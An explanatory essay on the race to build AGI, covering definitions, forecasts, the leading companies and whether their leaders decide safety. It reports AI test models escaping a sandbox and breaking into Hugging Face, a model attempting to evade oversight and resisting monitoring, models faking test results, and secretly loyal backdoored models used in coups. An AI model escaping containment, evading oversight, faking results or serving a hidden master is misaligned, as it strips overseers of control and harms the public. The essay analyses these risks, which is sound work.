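# Which Company Will Build Artificial General Intelligence First, and Does It Matter Who Runs It?

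## What "first to AGI" means and who is in the running

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Most earlier AI programs did one thing, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents do many things, and several companies in the United States and China are trying to widen that range until little is left that only a person can do. The president of OpenAI, one of these companies, says he thinks OpenAI has already succeeded.

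People who worry about the dangers of AI have argued for years about which company will build AGI first and how much it matters. They often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "AGI", "first" and "a safe result".

### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter leaves open how many jobs make up "most", whether physical jobs count, and who judges whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

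Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI in 2019, had commercial rights to its technology only until AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. By that definition, the first company to reach AGI might simply have been the one best at selling its products. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed on payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

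Forecasters need something firmer, since somebody eventually has to rule on who was right. Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, has a long-running question on the date of the first general AI system. Its criteria also appear on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, under the title Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. One unified system has to do all of the following:

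- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who know their business try to tell it from a human being by exchanging text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- score at least 75 percent in every subject, and 90 percent on average, on a broad set of exam questions
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

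A company that makes only chatbots and coding agents could manage three of these and fail on the car. That may be part of the reason the forecasts are later than what the companies themselves say. In a 2026 Metaculus snapshot of about 1,900 forecasters, the median date was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

A third approach considers only the job of building AI, rather than human work in general. Automated AI research means AI systems think of changes to training methods, write the code, run the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. This milestone gets so much attention because each generation of systems could speed up the making of the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company was aiming for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's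 *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred defining that goal to trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

AI models already do some of the work of developing AI. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal index from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, in which its Claude models led 26 percent of the measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic was measuring its own work, and its researchers still set the tasks and supervise. Benaich, an investor in AI companies, adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without human involvement.

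An invented example shows how three companies could each truthfully claim to have reached AGI first, under different definitions. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 Anthropic has a model that runs its research program, both choosing and carrying out the experiments, and that the company uses it only in-house. That summer, OpenAI starts selling an agent that does most paid work better than the people who now do it. In the autumn, Google DeepMind, which also makes models for robots, demonstrates a single system that fools the judges, passes the exams, writes the code and assembles the model Ferrari. Anthropic would be first to automate AI research, OpenAI would be first by its own charter, and Google DeepMind would be first by the Metaculus criteria.

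Definitions of AGI vary more widely than these three, and Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by some older ones, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On that view, generality is separate from skill, so an early language model could be general without being very good, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn far more from far less reading. Anyone who accepts the 2023 argument must think that the race to AGI is over and that the race worth watching is to something beyond it.

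### Building, announcing and releasing

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, "first" could mean the first company to build a working system, to announce it, or to make it available to people outside the company.

OpenAI claimed a milestone with GPT-6 Astra before the public could use the model. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing the unreleased model as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had planned for September. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. It released the model in stages starting on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying subscribers to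 follow. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI announced AGI that week. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), but he left readers to decide for themselves. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. His remark is weak evidence about the model because it was a personal opinion from the president of a company preparing to sell its shares to the public, at a valuation that Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, gives as $852 billion. Altman had gone further in one respect. Latent Space cites an August interview in which he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved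 internally by December 2026, though this estimate was about building AGI and implies nothing about its release.

OpenAI's rivals may be slower to say they have built AGI. If the newsletter article *AGI Forecasting* reports him correctly, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would require AGI to form its own questions and hypotheses and test them, and he thinks current models fall short because they do not keep learning after deployment. A company whose leader holds that standard could build what OpenAI would call AGI before anyone else, but not claim to have done so until after its competitors had made the same claim.

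Betting sites differ on which date counts. According to the terms Octagon AI reproduces, a contract on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, pays out if any company officially and explicitly announces AGI before April 2028. The contract doesn't require the system to meet any performance standard. The Metaculus question does require a system that meets its criteria, but it uses the date when a description of that system first becomes public. Under that rule, a laboratory that built a qualifying system in January and kept it secret would lose to a competitor that built one in February and published a description in March.

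The date a system is built matters most for safety, because the system can do a lot before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system that automates research would also do its most important work inside the company, and outsiders might not learn of it for months, or until the next model appeared.

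### The contenders

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a business to build AGI first. In 2026 they gave an 87 percent chance that the developer would be part of a for-profit corporation and, in a separate question, an 11 percent chance that it would be part of a government project.

| Developer | Founded | Who runs it | Who legally controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the for-profit company's board |
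| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei | Its board, a majority of which a separate trust has the power to choose |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 (merged with Google Brain in 2023) | Demis Hassabis | Alphabet, Google's parent, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and which Musk controls |
| Meta | 2004 | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
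| DeepSeek (China) | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Liang, whose hedge fund financed it |
| Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models (China) | 1999 | Eddie Wu | Public shareholders, with a partnership of senior managers nominating most of the board |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Private owners; the company has not published how the votes divide |

Several of these companies are connected through OpenAI. Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research organization, according to index.vn. Musk and Sutskever now run competitors, and former senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. So arguments in this field about whether it matters who is in charge are often about a few people who have worked together and fallen out.

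The last two columns of the table can list different people. Hassabis runs his laboratory inside a company that other people control, and Amodei answers to a board. Zuckerberg and Musk answer to almost nobody within their own firms. Ownership also makes it harder to say which company won. Under the rules of the Manifold question *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, if Meta bought Anthropic and supplied the money and computers, but Anthropic still led the research, Anthropic would count as the winner. That rule is sensible for settling a bet, but it may identify the wrong company for safety purposes, since the buyer could overrule the researchers.

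Benaich describes a three-way race at the front between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different leaders on different rankings. Forecasts favor the same three companies but order them differently. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) had Alphabet at 34.6 percent, OpenAI at 21.2 and Anthropic at 18.2. By 2026, the figures shown beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* were 33.1 percent for Alphabet, 26.4 for Anthropic and 21.6 for OpenAI. The Manifold question on human-level AGI, which excludes physical work, gives OpenAI and Microsoft together 29 percent, Google 24, Anthropic 12, xAI 10 and Meta 6.

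Fewer than a hundred people made each of the Metaculus forecasts, and the Manifold bettors risk only play money, so a gap of five points between two companies means little. The forecasters' and bettors' uncertainty about which company will be first seems a more solid finding, since no company gets much more than a third of the probability on any of these lists.

### What a safe outcome would be

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a problem because developers train a modern model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and the model may learn to pursue something they didn't intend. For instance, a model rewarded for answers that look right to a grader may learn to make answers look right even when they are wrong.

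Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A badly aligned system need not lead to this, as long as somebody notices the fault and can retrain the system or switch it off. The worry is about systems capable enough to prevent people from doing so. OpenAI's Astra is a mild, present-day case. Stan reports that OpenAI concedes the model still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight, and Axios adds that it was harder to monitor than OpenAI would like in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI also said the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so the company can still catch a good deal, but it called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious.

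In this debate, "safety outcome" means whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe, which could happen in three ways. The first is loss of control. The second is misuse, where a system does what its user wants and the user wants to do enormous harm. Astra's hacking ability is the obvious current example. OpenAI put it in its "critical" category, meaning that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The third is a seizure of power, in which a small group, perhaps a government or the leadership of the company that built the system, uses AI to gain enough control over one or more countries that nobody else can reverse it. OpenAI writes that it does not want "power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Lost jobs, biased answers and ordinary accidents are also real harms, but they are not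 what people mean when they ask whether the first company to AGI will get everyone killed or subjugated.

Alignment in this sense helps prevent loss of control but does nothing to prevent a seizure of power, because a perfectly obedient system would help its owners take over if they told it to. A company's leaders therefore matter in different ways depending on the danger. For loss of control, it matters whether they will spend time and money on alignment while a competitor is catching up. For misuse, much depends on whom they give access to and what they block. For a seizure of power, it matters what they want for themselves and whether anyone could stop them.

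OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise is workable only if people can tell who is close, and there is little reason to make it unless the character of the leading project affects how things turn out. Altman still talks as though it does. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he maintains that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves.

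Two questions remain. Which company will build AGI first? And will its leaders determine whether the outcome is safe, or would competitors, investors and governments push anyone in their position toward much the same decisions?

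## The view that the first developer and its leaders will decide the outcome

OpenAI's founders thought that the leaders of the first developer would decide the outcome. Elon Musk put this most bluntly in an email of December 2018, ten months after he resigned as OpenAI's co-chair. He wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant next to Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and that, unfortunately, "humanity's future is in the hands of" somebody he named. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces the email without the name.

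One person can hold humanity's future only if several other things are true. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. One developer reaches AGI before the others.
2. Its lead lasts, or grows, enough that nobody else can correct its mistakes.
3. Safety depends on what people choose to do during that period.
4. Only a few people make those choices, and they could choose otherwise.

If all four hold, it matters a great deal who those few people are, and anyone who cares about safety has a reason to become one of them or to influence who does.

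The conclusion depends on every premise. If three companies reach AGI within a few weeks of each other, no single company decides the outcome, and the least careful of the three may matter more than the first. If one company is clearly first, but the next is close enough behind that its systems can find and contain whatever the first one let loose, the first company's mistakes are harmful but not irreversible. The third premise fails if alignment is so easy that even a careless company gets it right, or so hard that even a careful one fails. The fourth fails if anyone running the company would end up doing the same things, because investors would replace a chief executive who slowed down or competitors would overtake the company.

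Any of these failures would mean that the outcome no longer depends on the character of whoever is first, but none would make the world safe. A crowded race might well be more dangerous than a lopsided one. An argument with four steps is also easy to overrate. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41 percent chance.

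People who hold this view care about the size of the lead because a larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work. A company that is six months ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can use three months for testing and still be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that in the race between the United States and China, every "month of lead will matter for safety too", and that the risks are greatest if the race is tight. The extra time helps only if the leader uses it for safety, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

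### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the second premise its most extreme form. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition, under which a project has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

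A project that used such an advantage could become a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. An agency could reach this position by making a breakthrough in AI, then using its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most for its own security.

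Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. He thought a good singleton could end arms races that separate states can't, but he worried that a bad one would have no other states to correct it. Today a badly run country may lose people to emigration, fall behind, be invaded or copy a better-run country's ideas. None of these could happen to a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but he included slow routes such as the gradual growth of world government, so this is not an estimate of the chance that an AI company takes over.

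In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group for the book, one person offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent, since a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the victory. The same person also cited the United States just after it built the atomic bomb, when it might have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once. Katja Grace, who ran the group, replied that even then, it would have been hard for any small group involved to take control itself. I think her point is a bigger problem for the four-premise argument than the one about disease and allies.

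 The physicists at Los Alamos built the bomb first, and the government decided how to use it.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even if AI made the team 10,000 times as productive, the team would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The leading companies now have budgets far above a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller productivity multiple, though still a large one.

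Kokotajlo (2019) disputes a similar objection, that sudden jumps in technology are rare, projects buy and steal each other's ideas, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. Much of the disagreement is about whether automated AI research would turn a small lead into a large one.

The four-premise argument doesn't require the first developer to dominate the world, though. If a company's system escapes human control and copies itself widely, a competitor one month behind may already be too late to help. The lead needed for loss of control is therefore only longer than the time it takes for a mistake to become permanent, while seizing power requires a lead large enough to overcome governments and armies.

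Politicians have applied the idea to countries instead of companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argue that a race based on this belief could end in defeat, war or humanity losing control of AI. The danger of war also counts against the second premise. A country that expects its rival's lead to be decisive has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the rival first, so a lead may be unusually hard to keep if everyone believes it will be decisive.

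### How fear of DeepMind shaped OpenAI

The emails of OpenAI's founders, made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and its replies, show people acting on these ideas. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom by the end of 2015, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*.

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the court document containing his message.

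A month later Altman proposed a way to govern the project. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In his proposal, Altman also called a "distributed version of the future" the safest, which is hard to reconcile with five people deciding for the world.

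OpenAI's founders never quite settled whether they wanted one careful leader or many equals. Brockman told a magazine's fact checker in March 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", which conflicts with the second premise. That January, Ilya Sutskever, the scientist among the founders, had written that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help some unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed.

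In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was writing about pay, and he wanted to offer researchers whatever it took. The message is good evidence of what Musk feared, but he gave no example of anything DeepMind's leaders had said or done, so it is poor evidence about the company itself.

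By July 2017 Sutskever wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a similar idea in its question of whether people can "engineer initial conditions so as to make an intelligence explosion survivable".

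The money led to a fight over control. The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. He said his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Sutskever and Brockman didn't believe he would give up control. On September 20, 2017 they wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create one, and said it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

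Musk had apparently told them that they would be protected because they could leave. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk broke off the talks that day. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this struggle. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so its selection is hardly neutral, but this message is also in the court file.

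### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter reflected part of this thinking when it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project close to AGI. Brockman had written in an email that January that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and the charter similarly cited a fear of late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

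OpenAI's promise would remove one competitor near the end, giving the leading developer less reason to hurry. That developer would also gain a skilled team and perhaps a great many computers. OpenAI would give up its chance to be first, and people who only wanted to win would have had little reason to put such a promise in writing.

The charter's promise to yield leaves OpenAI a lot of room, however. OpenAI itself judges whether a competitor is safety-conscious, and it would work out the terms case by case. If the leading project looks careless, the promise doesn't apply, and by the same reasoning OpenAI should race harder. Musk's opinion of DeepMind would have ruled it out. The charter also doesn't cover a near tie, in which two companies each have a better-than-even chance of success within two years and each could wait for the other to yield. Another clause requires OpenAI to be "on the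 cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that followed both clauses would keep racing until a project it trusted was close to success.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the promise as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. Altman (2026) leaves the promise out of *Our principles*, saying only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But Altman's text doesn't withdraw the promise, and OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026. Even so, competitors who might once have counted on the promise now have less reason to.

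### A more careful developer

This view can hold even if nobody solves alignment completely. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk who is married to Anthropic's president, argues that alignment is a matter of degree. The first systems with roughly human abilities may only need to be aligned well enough for people to use them safely, and fairly basic measures could improve the odds of that without a scientific breakthrough. If one company is more willing than another to invest in those measures, it could matter which of them builds AGI first.

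Suppose two companies each discover that their best model sometimes fakes its test results. One spends a month finding out why, retrains the model and has a second model check its work. The other only trains away the particular trick its testers noticed. Neither company has solved alignment, but the first is less likely to put a model that is deceiving it in charge of its research program.

Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four ways to reduce the danger, alongside alignment research, information security, and standards and monitoring. He thinks that even a small improvement in any of them could noticeably help. He also admits that this one is highly controversial and that many of his readers assume it does more harm than good. (Anthropic's founders would add that a careful company at the front can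 improve its competitors' behavior too.)

Karnofsky's argument makes the third premise easier to accept, because care can help even if it doesn't guarantee success. It still depends on basic measures working on the systems that matter, and on someone being able to tell in advance which company is the careful one, which has proved difficult. In 2023 some people favored OpenAI and Anthropic over DeepMind because DeepMind relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward), which they thought was more likely to produce systems that seek power. All three companies now use it heavily.

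### When the leader is the danger

In the darker version of the view, the leader may lack the good intentions of Karnofsky's careful developer. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt this.

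The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. An AI workforce could be loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the law, and it would not be deterred by the risk of prosecution or of harming neighbors in a crowd.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone with enough access to a model's training might teach it to behave normally for everybody but serve one person when it had the chance. If the army then bought the model, it would still be loyal to that person. Finally, a few senior staff could keep for themselves a system that outdid the best human experts at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to build up their power for some time before attempting a coup.

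This version relies on the second premise as heavily as Bostrom does, because a would-be dictator needs abilities that others can't match, but it leads to different advice. Finding a careful leader and helping that person win makes sense if the main danger is carelessness, but if the danger is the leader's own ambition, helping anyone to a commanding lead is risky, however well that person talks about safety. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing frontier systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sutskever and Brockman took much the same position in 2017, when they objected to the structure Musk wanted even though he said he had no wish to control AGI.

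An AI-enabled coup may also let a misaligned AI system take power for itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter points out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

### Does the view just flatter the people who hold it?

Critics complain that every AI company can use this argument. A company's founders can decide that whoever is ahead can't be trusted, and conclude that the responsible thing is to build AGI themselves. This reasoning has helped bring more companies into the race. OpenAI began as an answer to Google, former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI.

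The emails support the complaint. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Eight years later, OpenAI concedes that its best model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. In the 2018 email, Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He may well have been sincere, but people will be slow to question a belief that also helps them hire and raise money.

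The argument for starting a more careful company can be convenient for its founders and still be right. Whether the company reduces the danger depends on how much safer it is than its rivals, how likely it is to be first, and how much harm the extra competition does. Founders tend to argue about the first of these, but the other two matter just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if an existing company is first and 14 percent if the newcomer is. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first, its entry cuts the overall risk by two percentage points. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by three points whoever wins, the newcomer has increased the overall risk by one point, even though it was right about being more careful.

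Altman now criticizes the desire to be in charge of AGI. After an alleged arson attack on his home in April 2026, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that he meant "the totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, and that he proposed sharing the technology widely. In *Our principles* he adds that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." This position is also convenient, because OpenAI could give everybody access and remain the company that everybody depends on. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman contrasts a few powerful companies with wide access for users, and leaves out a world of many competing providers.

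The argument that the first developer's character decides the outcome would be more convincing if a company accepted it when it favored a competitor. People who believe it should be willing to help a more careful competitor win, as OpenAI's charter promised to do. No frontier company has yet given a competitor that help.

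## The view that a careful company at the front can pull the others up

Anthropic's founders think a careful AI company can make its competitors more careful too, and so reduce the danger even if someone else builds AGI first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety work for fear that the others will overtake it. The founders offer this as an answer to the complaint that another AI company only makes the race worse.

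If Amodei is right, the case for a careful newcomer is stronger. In the invented example above, the newcomer was safer than its rival but still raised the overall risk by one percentage point, because the added competition made everyone hurry. If the rival also copied enough of the newcomer's methods to cut its own risk by three points, the newcomer's entry would instead lower the overall risk by one point. Whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk therefore depends partly on how much its rivals copy and how much its entry speeds them up.

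### How the pull is supposed to work

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He thinks it is commonly misread as building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

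Amodei describes several of these forces. Anthropic publishes a safety method, and other companies adopt it. Recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and the companies they turned down become interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs them, and he thinks people underestimate them for that reason.

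Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension here". A leading company has more power to pull the others up, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If a company in second place can have most of this influence, it has much less reason to try to be first. Amodei has said that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, but he hasn't offered any way to measure the difference. A company can also be at the frontier without being ahead. It could match its rivals' best models, and so have the standing it needs to influence them, without being the one that pushes them to go faster.

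### Published methods

The clearest example of a practice spreading from Anthropic is the frontier safety policy, a company's published plan for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic released the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then promises. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first two and a half years and wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had also built filters like Anthropic's for bioweapons content. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks.

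Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity between the companies' frameworks doesn't prove Anthropic influenced the others, because all of them were under the same pressure from regulators. The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. No law required a safety framework in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably took the idea from Anthropic, although governments were already asking companies about their safety plans. Most of the other companies followed only after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

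Regulation and imitation are hard to separate here because lawmakers borrowed ideas from the companies. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws that followed. This is perhaps the best evidence for Amodei's theory, though he puts more weight on markets. Once a voluntary practice becomes a legal minimum, it binds even companies that don't care about their reputation.

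But a company can easily copy a document without taking the care that is supposed to go with it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, though xAI and Mistral had made the promise in Seoul.

Embedded evaluators spread faster. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them and called on governments to require them of its competitors. A White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. Judging by the dates alone, this looks like a race to the top that took two months.

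But one of Amodei's two stated reasons for the September proposal was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. He thought that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident "had happened to them". OpenAI hardly needed Anthropic's example to see why it might want outsiders checking its work, since its own agents had carried out the attack. The incident probably explains why both companies acted that autumn, though imitation may explain why they chose the same remedy.

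Staged releases present a similar difficulty. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but until June gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. OpenAI was similarly cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. It may have learned from Anthropic, but it had also found that its own model was dangerously good at hacking, so it could have come up with the same precaution independently.

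### Recruits, customers and the public

Amodei is most confident about the influence of recruits. When candidates accept a job because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a few hundred researchers are worth a great deal to these companies, and many of those researchers care about safety. More than 1,000 AI workers, including staff at Anthropic's main rivals, recently backed a call for ways to slow frontier development.

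The evidence is thin, however. Amodei doesn't name a practice, a company or a date, and he isn't well placed to know what persuaded his competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that it can send a false signal, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. The rejected company may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

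Staff can also leave because they think a company isn't careful enough. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". If recruits can make companies more careful by explaining their choices, people who quit Anthropic should be able to do the same to it.

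Amodei's own examples of how customers behave are mixed evidence for this view. According to Constantin, Amodei told a critic in October that Anthropic's biological safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that rivals sometimes used this as a selling point against the company. At least in that market, some customers favored companies with looser filters.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of the danger thresholds in its policy, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It admitted in February that this mostly hadn't happened. A company will have trouble convincing Congress if it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous, and Anthropic was unsure about the biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that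 the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. In their March 2026 analysis, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave its reasons in such a structured way. They also noted that Anthropic largely assesses itself.

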